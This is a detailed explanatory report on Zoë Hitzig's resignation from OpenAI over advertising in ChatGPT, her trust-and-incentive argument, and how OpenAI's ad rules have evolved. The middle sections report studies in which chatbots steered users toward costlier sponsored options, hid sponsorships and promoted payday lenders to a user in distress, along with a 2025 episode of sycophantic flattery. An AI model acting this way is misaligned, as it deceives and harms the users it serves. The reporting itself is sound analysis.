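# Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT

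## Who Zoë Hitzig is and how she came to leave OpenAI

Zoë Hitzig is an economist and poet who worked for two years as a researcher at OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and gave her reasons two days later in a guest essay for the New York Times. She worried about what advertising would do, over time, to a company whose users confide in its product, though she did not object to advertising as such. OpenAI had already published promises about how it would handle ads, and the dispute is about whether users have reason to believe promises that the company may later profit from breaking. This report's account of her essay relies on press reports that quote it.

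### Career

Hitzig earned an undergraduate degree in mathematics at Harvard and an MPhil in the history and philosophy of science at Cambridge, according to Stanford Law School's conference biography, *Zoë Hitzig*. She completed a doctorate in economics at Harvard in 2023, working on privacy, transparency and algorithms in markets. The Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy's faculty profile, *Zoë Hitzig*, lists a junior fellowship at the Harvard Society of Fellows, a research post for early-career scholars, from 2023 to 2026. She has published two books of poems, *Mezzanine* and *Not Us Now*.

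The fellowship overlapped with her time at OpenAI, where she was a research scientist. By her own account, as summarized in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she guided safety policies and helped shape how the company built and priced its models. The pricing work is relevant to her resignation because advertising is one way to fund a product that most people use for free. Her publications from these years include a study of how people use ChatGPT and theoretical work on auctions that protect bidders' privacy.

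### OpenAI's turn to advertising

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier said in a public conversation at Harvard that he hated ads. He said they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with the company serving that user, and called combining them with AI "uniquely unsettling". SmarterX quoted him as adding, "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us."

Reports disagree about when Altman called ads a "last resort". Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026) gives October 2024, and SmarterX gives May. The correct date is 1 May 2024. An opinion column, DT Next's *For whose sake*, places the remark in Harvard's Memorial Church in spring. Harvard Magazine (2024) and Josephy and Ravi's *'That's the Miracle'*, in the student newspaper, both report that Altman spoke there on 1 May, though neither mentions the comment on ads. The recording's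 listing, Start Here's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University*, gives the same date and place, and Tubefilter also calls the occasion a "fireside chat".

Altman described a different way to fund free access that day. According to Tubefilter, he said OpenAI meant to have "rich" people keep paying for its products so that people who could not afford them could use ChatGPT for free. Economists call this a cross-subsidy, in which a firm charges one group of customers more to pay for another group's access. He also said, in remarks collected by Search Engine Land, that he liked people paying for ChatGPT and knowing that advertisers had not influenced the answers. He later softened, saying there was probably "some cool ad product" that would be a net gain for the user, though he did not yet know what it was.

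OpenAI had a clear financial reason to run ads. It was spending cash very fast. By its own count it had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, but the great majority paid nothing. Altman put the company's commitments, mostly for data centres, at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. PPC Land, a news site for the advertising trade, cited December 2025 projections that OpenAI would need roughly $200 billion in revenue to turn a profit in 2030. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival lab Google DeepMind, said at Davos that the move felt early and that perhaps OpenAI needed the revenue.

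On 2 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT because Google's Gemini models were catching up. OpenAI postponed advertising and several other projects as a result. That same month, The Information reported, according to PPC Land, that OpenAI employees had discussed several ad designs, including one that would have given sponsored information preferential treatment in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI publicly ruled out that design six weeks after the code red.

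### The ads principles and the first test

OpenAI announced the ads on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), written by Fidji Simo, who headed the company's consumer products as chief executive of applications. Simo presented ads as a way to widen access. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Go, a low-cost subscription, in 171 countries since August, and on the day of the announcement it brought Go to the United States at $8 a month. Ads would appear on the Free and Go tiers, but not for business customers or subscribers to Plus, at $20 a month, and Pro, at $200.

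Simo set out five promises, under the heading "Our ads principles":

1. Mission alignment. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "benefits all of humanity". Advertising, the company promises, will always serve that mission and the aim of "making AI more accessible".
2. Answer independence. "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI optimizes answers for what is "most helpful to you", and ads are "always separate and clearly labeled".
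3. Conversation privacy. OpenAI keeps conversations "private from advertisers", and "we never sell your data to advertisers".
4. Choice and control. Users control how OpenAI uses their data. They can switch personalization off and delete the data behind their ads whenever they like. "We'll always offer a way to not see ads in ChatGPT", the company writes, and it names an ad-free subscription as one such way.
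5. Long-term value. "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI also undertakes to put "user trust and user experience over revenue".

Outsiders can easily check whether an ad has a label and whether OpenAI still sells an ad-free subscription. It is much harder to tell from a chat window whether OpenAI's engineers optimize for time spent in the product, or whether an advertiser's money has influenced an answer. The privacy promise restricts only what advertisers may see. OpenAI can still use software to read a conversation and choose an ad for it, and the system worked that way from the first day.

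OpenAI began the test on 9 February and set out its terms in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The test covered logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go tiers. Ads appeared below ChatGPT's answer, separate from it and labelled as sponsored. OpenAI excluded users who had said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be minors, and barred ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

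OpenAI chose ads by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats, and the user's past interactions with ads. Someone looking up recipes might see an ad for a meal kit or a grocery delivery service. If several advertisers matched, OpenAI showed the one most relevant to the chat first. In January Simo had written only of products relevant to "your current conversation", although the promised switch for personalization implied that OpenAI would use more than that. Users could turn off the use of past chats and memory, dismiss an ad, ask why they were seeing it, or delete their ad data. They could also turn off ads entirely without paying, but they would then get fewer free messages a day. OpenAI's post offered this option to Free users; Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* reported that Go subscribers had it too.

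OpenAI gave advertisers only totals, such as how many times people had viewed or clicked an ad, and no access to chats, chat histories, memories or personal details. It was asking about $60 per thousand views, according to a report by The Information that Tubefilter cites. That is three times what Meta charges on average. Tubefilter found it odd that OpenAI would charge so much while supplying less data than Facebook or YouTube. PPC Land's interpretation was that advertisers were paying for context. A person who asks ChatGPT about marathon training may mention an old injury, a target pace and the date of the race, while a search engine would receive only the words "running shoes".

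### Anthropic's campaign and the week of the resignation

By the time the test started, Anthropic, a competitor that makes the chatbot Claude, had turned advertising in chatbots into a public dispute. On 4 February it announced that Claude would stay free of ads, and it bought two commercials for that weekend's Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. The commercials showed people in private conversation with an AI that interrupted them to promote a product. The tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The commercials did not name OpenAI, but it was clear which company they meant.

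Altman responded on 5 February on TBPN, a live technology talk show. He admitted that the commercials were funny but called them "clearly dishonest" because they showed ads inside the chatbot's replies, which OpenAI's most important ads principle forbade. "We are not stupid," he said, adding that users would rightly leave if the company did this. He also contrasted OpenAI's free product with what he called "an expensive product to rich people", and claimed that ChatGPT had more free users in Texas than Claude had users in the whole United States.

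Altman was right about the format of the ads, since the test that began four days later did keep them out of the answers. His reply did not settle whether OpenAI would continue to keep them out once it depended on the revenue, which is the question Hitzig took up. Anthropic could also withdraw its own pledge, and had said it would be open about its reasons "should we need to revisit this approach".

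The test began and Hitzig resigned on Monday 9 February, the day after the game. Her essay appeared on Wednesday the 11th. It has run under two headlines, and SiliconANGLE used "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit". In it she wrote that the first ads would probably follow OpenAI's principles, but she feared that later ones would not. Several people left AI companies publicly that week, including the head of a safeguards team at Anthropic. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous* called hers arguably the most attention-grabbing of these departures, because she warned of something specific and close at hand, while the Anthropic researcher had spoken of an unnamed crisis.

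### Anthropic and Johns Hopkins

A month after resigning, Hitzig had a new employer, Anthropic. On 11 March 2026, the company announced the Anthropic Institute, which studies the risks and social effects of powerful AI and reports on them to the public. The date comes from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, leads the institute, which combined three existing teams: one that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, one that studies how people use AI, and one that tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

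Anthropic named Hitzig as one of three founding hires, with Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, and the economist Anton Korinek. Her task was "to connect our economics work to model training and development". Her work at OpenAI had been similar, spanning economic research and model development.

Anthropic competes directly with OpenAI and had spent heavily on a campaign against the practice she resigned over. It announced her hiring after her essay appeared, so the essay's first readers could not have known of it. Anthropic did not say when she had accepted the job. Anyone who cites her today as a former OpenAI insider is also citing an employee of its rival, who has a commercial interest in her argument that she did not publicly have when she made it. However, readers can test her claims about incentives against what OpenAI has published and done.

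She also continued her academic work. She was due to speak about AI and the concentration of power on 14 April 2026 at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Johns Hopkins University has appointed her assistant professor in its School of Government and Policy in Washington. The school's profile describes her as "incoming" and "currently at the Anthropic Institute", so she had not started the job when the profile was written, and it is unclear whether she has since.

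## Her argument about trust and incentives, premise by premise

"I don't believe ads are immoral or unethical," Hitzig wrote, in a passage Tangermann quotes in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. AI is expensive to run, and she accepted that ads could pay for much of it. She predicted that OpenAI's first ads would follow its rules but doubted that later ones would, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". OpenAI therefore cannot answer her by pointing out that its first ads followed the rules.

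Her essay makes two arguments. The first is that people told ChatGPT private things partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them, and that ads drawing on those conversations could manipulate them. The second is that OpenAI's promises might not prevent this harm. She argues that advertising rewards a company for holding people's attention and targeting them more precisely, and that companies with those incentives break promises that nobody enforces, as she thinks Facebook did.

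Hitzig already had these concerns before she resigned. The Intelligence Horizon's *Zoë Hitzig Left OpenAI. Here's What She Told Us Weeks Before* is a podcast interview from her last weeks at the company, well before Anthropic announced her hiring. The episode notes list, among other topics, where a company's incentives diverge from its users' and the need for strong governance of AI companies.

### People told ChatGPT unusually private things

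Hitzig called users' conversations "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", and gave medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God as examples. The obvious place to check this is a study she co-wrote, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which examines how the chatbot's use grew and changed from its launch to July 2025. Most of its seven authors are from OpenAI's economic research team.

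The team randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a DeepLearning.AI summary. (OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million conversations, apparently meaning messages.) All the messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans. No researcher read them; a language model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The team compared the model's labels with human judgments on a separate set of chats.

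Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health, was the largest broad category, at 28.3% of messages. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9%. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* cites that figure to rebut the idea that AI is becoming people's therapist. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) puts healthcare at more than 5% of all messages.

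At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is about 48 million daily messages on relationships and personal reflection. The volume is therefore large, even though these shares look small beside Hitzig's description. OpenAI also reports that one in four of its more than 800 million weekly users, or about 200 million people, asks about healthcare in a given week. An advertiser interested in people with a certain illness would care how many users had mentioned it even once.

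Topic labels also miss some private material. If someone asks ChatGPT to improve a letter to a divorce lawyer, the message probably counts as writing. Surveys avoid this problem by asking people what they use the chatbot for. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which 47% of respondents had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, 35% for personal finances and 27% for mental health support. These figures are compatible with the message study, because someone who asks about depression once and about recipes every day counts in the survey as a user of mental health support.

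The evidence therefore supports the claim that ChatGPT holds a very large amount of private material. It is less clear that this material has "no precedent", because people have typed their symptoms into search engines for decades, and neither the study nor the survey compares ChatGPT conversations with search histories.

### They believed it had no ulterior agenda

Hitzig wrote that people confided in ChatGPT "in part because" they believed they were talking to something with "no ulterior agenda". Usage data cannot establish this claim about people's motives. The survey respondents who discussed their health and money with ChatGPT also had clear reservations about its privacy, so they were not simply naive.

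A simpler explanation is that people confide in chatbots because it is useful. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes earlier interviews in which Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT users continually weighed privacy against usefulness and convenience. Some accepted the risk to get a better answer, while others removed identifying details or avoided certain tasks. The interviewers also found that some users misunderstood how chatbots process data, which fits Hitzig's account somewhat better.

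But people can distrust how a company handles their data and still trust its product's advice. A patient may worry that a clinic's computers are insecure and still assume that the doctor isn't paid on commission. Hitzig's argument depends only on trust in the advice, which none of this research measured directly.

Her complaint also has a version that does not depend on what users believed, which is that OpenAI changed how it could use their chats after they had written them. Before the ad test began on 9 February 2026, no advertiser could pay to reach people through ChatGPT. Once it began, OpenAI could use people's earlier chats to choose which ads to show them.

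### Ads built on that record could manipulate people

Hitzig warned that advertising based on these conversations could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". This is the most serious claim in the trust argument and has the least direct evidence.

Chatbots are persuasive, but on average no more so than people. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 121 randomized trials that found AI as good as humans at changing attitudes and behaviour, and a later one of eight studies that found no significant overall difference. Personal information may make chatbots more persuasive. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 was about 1.8 times as persuasive as human debaters when it had personal details about its opponent.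 That result comes from debates, and selling a product may be easier or harder than winning an argument.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the commercial case in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They had 23 language models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site. In the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, they suggested but did not require favouring certain sponsoring airlines. A user then asked for help with a trip, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight or a comparable one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

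When details in the message suggested that a customer was well-off, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time on average, compared with 49% when the customer seemed poor. On average this favored the people least able to afford the fare, but it also means that incidental personal details affected which customers the models steered towards the worse deal, which is close to what Hitzig feared.

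In another part of the experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers examined how models presented a sponsored alternative when they brought one up anyway. They found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of these cases, and GPT-5.1 failed to do so in 89%. Without that disclosure, a customer could check every fact in the answer and still not learn that the alternative was sponsored.

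Maier and colleagues ran their replication on ten newer models with publicly available weights and two older OpenAI models from the original set, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten newer models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which AI model judges the replies. For the same replies from the ten newer models, the rate was 47% with the strictest judge and 71% with the most lenient.

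A simple defence also worked in the replication. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1% and zero. "Let alone prevent" is therefore too pessimistic for purchases decided on price, at least if the user thinks to ask for a table. A table is less help to someone who isn't comparing products. In another test, the user described being in financial distress, and the two OpenAI models, instructed to promote payday lenders, did so in all 200 trials.

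Both teams tested answers that were steered to favour a sponsor. OpenAI's promise of answer independence rules this out, and its ads appear in separate, labelled boxes, which neither team studied. The experiments are therefore evidence of what could happen if OpenAI abandoned that promise. Steering the answers would probably take little effort, since a mild suggestion in the system prompt was enough in the experiments.

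The separation between ad and answer is also less complete than it sounds. Fidji Simo told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*, that the model does not know an ad is on the screen unless the user asks about it. If the user asks, she said, ChatGPT gives a completely neutral assessment, even an unflattering one. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* highlights her January remark that people would soon be able to ask an ad questions directly before buying. In such a conversation the model is discussing a paying advertiser's product, and its neutrality depends on how OpenAI has trained and instructed it.

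### Advertising rewards engagement and finer targeting

The incentive argument starts from how OpenAI earns money on ads. At launch, it reportedly charged advertisers per view. Under that pricing, a user who sends more messages creates more places to put an ad, so revenue grows with engagement. Advertisers will also pay more to reach someone likely to buy, which gives the company a reason to use more of what it knows about each person. Hitzig returned to the subject on the radio two weeks after the essay. The episode notes for GBH's *Do Ads Ruin AI Search Results?* summarize her view that ads bring "a troubling incentive structure into AI".

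Simo gave the best answer to this in an interview. It came out on the same day as Hitzig's essay, but she recorded it three days before the test began, so she was not responding to Hitzig. She said ChatGPT's advertising would look much more like Google's than like the Facebook ad business she had helped to build. Google's search ads depend on intent. When a person looks for running shoes, a shoe company pays to appear at that moment. Such a business earns most from people who are about to buy something and has less to gain from keeping them scrolling. Simo also said that ads would "probably forever" remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue.

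If she is right on both counts, the incentive is weaker than Hitzig supposed. But intent-based advertising still rewards finer targeting, and OpenAI's test already used past chats as well as the current question. The revenue forecast is not a commitment, and Heath thought it worth stress-testing because OpenAI was considering a stock market listing. Even if subscriptions bring in most of the income, a minority of a very large revenue can be a lot of money, and the people running the ad business will still look for ways to make it grow.

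Hitzig also suggested that OpenAI had already started to optimize for engagement, though reports differ on how firmly she put it. According to Gizmodo, she warned that the company "may already be" retreating from its principles, while The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* states outright that OpenAI is optimizing for engagement and making the chatbot more flattering.

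Gizmodo connects the charge to an episode in 2025, when a ChatGPT model became excessively flattering and at times fed users' delusions. It adds that experts have called such flattery a deliberate way to get people hooked. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it had made a mistake in training by giving too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

If OpenAI's explanation is true, the company did not intend the flattery. But the explanation does little to reassure anyone about the incentive, because it means that a model trained on what pleases people in the moment can learn to flatter them even if nobody wants it to. The episode is weak evidence against advertising in particular, though, because ChatGPT carried no ads in 2025. Competition for users and the hope of selling subscriptions were already reasons to make the product hard to stop using. Ads would add to that pressure,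 but the episode doesn't show how much.

### Promises that nothing enforces give way

Hitzig's next point is what economists call a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe when its maker will later gain by breaking it and nothing prevents that. She wanted real oversight, "not a blog post of principles", as SiliconANGLE quotes her. Her point holds even if no one at OpenAI lied in January, because a sincere promise could still become very expensive to keep three years later, with investors waiting.

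The natural reply is that OpenAI has a lot to lose. Altman had said that users would rightly leave if the company put ads inside its answers, and a business that depends on people's confidence has good reason to protect it. Reputation does keep many companies honest without outside enforcement. Suppose that breaking a promise would bring in a gain *G*, that users would find out with probability *p*, and that the company would then lose business worth *L*. Keeping the promise is more profitable as long as *p* × *L* is greater than *G*.

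Reputation works well for a promise that outsiders can easily check, such as the labels on ads, because *p* is close to one. It works badly for the promises about answers and time spent, which users cannot verify from a chat window. If manipulation is as hard to detect as Hitzig says, reputation protects users least where they most need it, so the two halves of her case support each other.

The size of *L* is uncertain too. Gizmodo reports that a survey by Forrester, a market research firm, found that 83% of respondents said they would keep using the free tier of ChatGPT after ads arrived. This supports OpenAI's side by suggesting that most people consider ads a fair exchange for a free product. It also makes the threat of users leaving less convincing. Gizmodo attributes the figure to two decades of social media having taught people to give up on privacy. Both interpretations go somewhat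 beyond what Forrester asked. The survey question was about ads, and people who tolerate a labelled box under an answer might still leave if they learned that someone had paid for the answer.

### Facebook as the precedent

Hitzig's main historical evidence is Facebook. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (2026), Hitzig wrote in her essay that the company once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and that both pledges eroded. She added that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that privacy changes Facebook had marketed as giving people more control did the opposite. "Found" is a little strong, because the commission alleged this about the 2009 changes in a complaint.

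Facebook is a good parallel in several respects. It also began with a free product and a vast store of personal material, and it made its promises before its advertising business grew large. But it is a single case, and Hitzig chose it because it ended badly. Estimating how often such promises fail would also require looking at ad-funded companies that kept theirs. The NYU Stern centre points to a more general pattern described by the writer Cory Doctorow. In his theory of "enshittification", platforms first attract users, then favour business customers, and finally squeeze the users. The theory describes a tendency, but not how likely any one company is to follow it.

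OpenAI also differs from Facebook in that it sells subscriptions, whereas Facebook earned almost all its revenue from advertising. Simo's comparison with Google relies on this difference. But Google's record is not entirely reassuring. The Decoder observes that its search ads have grown steadily more intrusive over the years, even though they are the standard example of advertising based on intent.

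The Facebook story also complicates Hitzig's claim that nothing enforces such promises. A regulator did act, though only after Facebook had changed its users' settings and made some people's information more public. A company that breaks a published promise therefore runs some legal risk, which OpenAI could reduce by openly rewriting its promise before acting against it.

### Ads as a way of paying for access

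OpenAI's executives have mostly defended the ads with a different argument, that they help people who cannot pay. Altman said ads bring AI to users who could not afford a subscription. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told a panel at Davos in January that the company's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026).

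This reply doesn't refute any of Hitzig's premises. Ads could fund access and also give OpenAI a reason to exploit what users have told it. But if ads do fund access, acting on her argument could deprive people of it, and her own research suggests that the loss would be substantial. By May 2025, ChatGPT's adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, according to OpenAI's summary of the study. Many of those new users would presumably go without ChatGPT if the only choice were a $20 subscription.

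Hitzig accepted that access matters, but she objected to what she called a "false choice" between shutting people out and exposing them to manipulation. She wrote that "the real question is not ads or no ads" but whether a company could avoid both exclusion and manipulation. The executives' defence defeats her argument only if a company could not avoid both, which depends on whether her proposed alternatives, such as subsidies from business customers and independent control of users' data, would work in practice.

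## What has become of OpenAI's advertising rules, and what could bind them

Hitzig predicted that later versions of ChatGPT's ads would depart from OpenAI's principles, but she set no deadline, so ten months cannot prove her wrong. OpenAI has nevertheless changed its advertising a great deal since 9 February 2026, and outsiders can now check some of its promises. Most of the changes were new formats and new uses of data, which may make ads more intrusive without breaking any promise.

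### Expansion and looser limits

OpenAI first reported results on 26 March, in an update to its launch post. It wrote that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. It announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and on 7 May it added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

OpenAI later gave two more favourable reports on its ads. In June, according to the marketing agency Noble Studios, OpenAI's David Dugan told an advertising festival in Cannes that the share of people dismissing an ad had halved since launch. OpenAI also said that ads had not measurably changed how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, described the company's measures of trust as "strong". Neither that post nor the March update gave a figure for trust or explained how OpenAI measures it.

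These reports are evidence against a quick backlash, but they don't test Hitzig's main worry, because people who don't notice manipulation would go on trusting the product. A falling dismissal rate could mean that people find the ads more useful or that they have stopped looking at them.

OpenAI later relaxed some of its launch limits. In February it had barred ads near health, politics and other sensitive topics only for the length of the test, and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. On 15 July, *The Problem with Ads in ChatGPT* (Huard, 2026) still listed healthcare and financial services among the banned ad categories. By 12 August OpenAI was allowing some ads in both categories, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), which reported four changes to the rules since March.

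Unlike those bans on what advertisers could sell, the February limit restricted which conversations could carry an ad. The evidence on that limit comes from SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing software. It ran more than 50,000 commercial prompts in 20 subject areas and found ads on 25.94% of them, according to Search Engine Land's *Study*. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* puts the figure for healthcare prompts at 28.69%, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. Ads also appeared on prompts about news and politics, and more than half of those ads were unrelated to the topic.

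All the prompts were commercial, so a "healthcare" prompt may have been about which toothbrush to buy, but OpenAI no longer keeps ads away from health as a subject. Of the changes, this comes closest to what Hitzig predicted, though OpenAI had set the limit for the test and had not made it one of the five principles. The test was also limited to logged-in adults, but OpenAI now describes in its help pages ads for logged-out users and ads with mature content for eligible logged-in users.

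### A different way of charging

According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI originally charged advertisers per view, has since added payment per click, and sells ad space through a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the textbook version, the seller ranks advertisers by their bid multiplied by a relevance score. The top-ranked advertiser wins and pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up.

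Suppose a bank bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5, and a budgeting app bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9. Multiplying bid by relevance gives the bank a score of 2.0 and the app 2.7. The app wins and pays about $2.22 a click, the price at which its score would equal the bank's. The outcome therefore depends heavily on both relevance and money. In February, OpenAI had mentioned only relevance as how it chose between competing advertisers.

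OpenAI wrote that by the end of August, most campaigns paid per click or used bidding aimed at an outcome such as a sale. This weakens Hitzig's argument about engagement, because an extra hour of idle chat earns OpenAI little if advertisers pay for clicks and sales. OpenAI's executives have said much the same. According to AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes*, the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wanted people to judge the ads by whether they helped users get things done.

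But the new pricing gives more reason for her other concern, finer targeting. OpenAI now earns more by predicting who will buy, and those predictions require data about each person.

### More data about each user

OpenAI began collecting some of that data from advertisers by introducing a pixel and a Conversions API. The pixel is code on an advertiser's website that reports what visitors do there, and the API lets the advertiser's servers send similar reports. OpenAI can use these reports to learn whether someone who clicked an ad went on to buy. Advertisers still receive only aggregated results, according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*.

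Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or the advertising IDs of Android phones, and OpenAI checks which of them belong to ChatGPT users. An advertiser can then exclude those users from its ads or, if there are at least 25,000 matches, aim ads at them. The news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT to see how the system worked, and its findings appear in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026). OpenAI told 404 Media that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours and that advertisers cannot see which people matched.

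The minimum of 25,000 is consistent with OpenAI's launch promise of "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". The lists don't break the privacy principle either, since advertisers send personal data to OpenAI but receive no conversations in return. An advertiser can still learn something from a click, though. If a lender's ad runs in conversations about debt, the lender knows that anyone who clicks it was probably discussing debt, and can attach a name if that person fills in a form. SE Ranking found that about one ad in seven was unrelated to its prompt, which makes such guesses less reliable, but they would become more reliable if OpenAI matched ads to conversations better.

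OpenAI's use of past conversations for ads now varies by place. Its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, still describes using signals from a person's wider ChatGPT use if they have personalization switched on. But in late August, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* described a version that used the current question, rough location and device, but not memory, and that would ask users before personalizing ads. OpenAI was then opening self-service ad sales in Europe and other regions, and the stricter version probably reflects local privacy law.

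In an email dated 30 April, OpenAI said it was sharing cookie IDs and email addresses with partners to advertise its own products on platforms such as Instagram. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that OpenAI had switched this on by default for free users, though they could turn it off. OpenAI said it did not share chats. This practice is separate from the ads in ChatGPT, but it shows that "choice and control" can mean a setting that people must find and change themselves.

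### Ads that people can talk to

The first ads were labelled boxes under an answer. By 1 April the advertising firm Smartly was helping to build an ad that could hold a conversation, and The Next Web (2026) warned that a dialogue resembling ChatGPT might make it harder to tell commercial content from answers. An OpenAI advertising executive interviewed in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* expected ads to become "very native", meaning that they would fit into the surrounding product.

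OpenAI announced Sponsored Agents on 16 September. On 5 October, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, it announced a visual ad format and wider measurement tools. The same month, it introduced automated changes to ads and described how a language model helps select which ads to show.

None of this contradicts answer independence as OpenAI worded it, and the company says its ads run on systems separate from the chat model. But a label works best when the ad is confined to a box. If a sponsor's software can converse with the user, the ad may still be labeled, but the user has to remember throughout the exchange whose interests the software serves.

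Wu and colleagues simulated flight bookings and found that when a customer asked for a particular airline, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 94% of the time. The models they tested had instructions mentioning the sponsors, but OpenAI says ChatGPT answers without such instructions.

### What an outside audit found

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed study of the ads, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, on 5 August. They used a "sock puppet audit", in which researchers create fake accounts and record what a system shows each one. They used neighbourhood demographics to build 91 accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they generated more than 127,000 conversations with 335 prompts and collected 3,602 ads from 191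 advertisers, or roughly one ad for every 35 conversations.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see ads. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% with each additional $1,000 of median household income. If that rate holds across the income range, an account $50,000 richer than another would have about 36% of its odds (between 28% and 47%, allowing for rounding in the 2% figure). The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but warned that their sample was too small to settle the matter.

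The study cannot explain the income pattern. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, or the accounts' conversations may have differed. The study does not show that OpenAI targets poorer people on purpose, but it complicates the company's argument about access, because all the ads already go to people who cannot afford an ad-free subscription, and the poorest of them may see the most.

The results favour OpenAI on the promises themselves. The researchers found the ads "clearly separated" from the answers. Retailers and information companies placed about 57% of the ads, and most ads promoted a company rather than a particular product. But the audit used invented accounts without years of real confidences, so it could not show what OpenAI's system does with the "archive of human candor" that concerned Hitzig. Three of the four researchers have since presented the work to a policy audience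 in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

It is harder to test whether advertisers influence the answers. SE Ranking found that ChatGPT did not cite the advertiser in 96.37% of placements. This is reassuring, but an answer can favour a company without citing it, and nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have cited these companies if they had not paid. A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same questions from accounts with and without ads, before and after a company starts to advertise, though this would still miss small or personalized effects.

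### The five promises in December 2026

| Principle | What OpenAI promised | Evidence since February | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Ads serve the mission and wider access to AI | OpenAI reports more than 1 billion weekly users and says ads help fund the free tier, without saying how much they contribute | Cannot be checked from outside |
| Answer independence | Ads do not influence answers, and are separate and labelled | The audit found ads clearly separated; SE Ranking found few advertisers among the cited sources | Separation kept when audited; influence cannot be fully checked |
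| Conversation privacy | Advertisers do not see chats, and OpenAI never sells them user data | Advertisers get totals, but can upload contact lists and report purchases back to OpenAI | No known breach; data use has grown |
| Choice and control | Users can switch off personalization, delete ad data and find a way to avoid ads | Ad-free subscriptions and the controls remain; The Decoder reports tracking by default for OpenAI's own marketing | Kept |
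| Long-term value | OpenAI does not optimize for time spent, and puts trust above revenue | Most campaigns now pay for clicks or outcomes; OpenAI has published no trust figures | Cannot be checked from outside |

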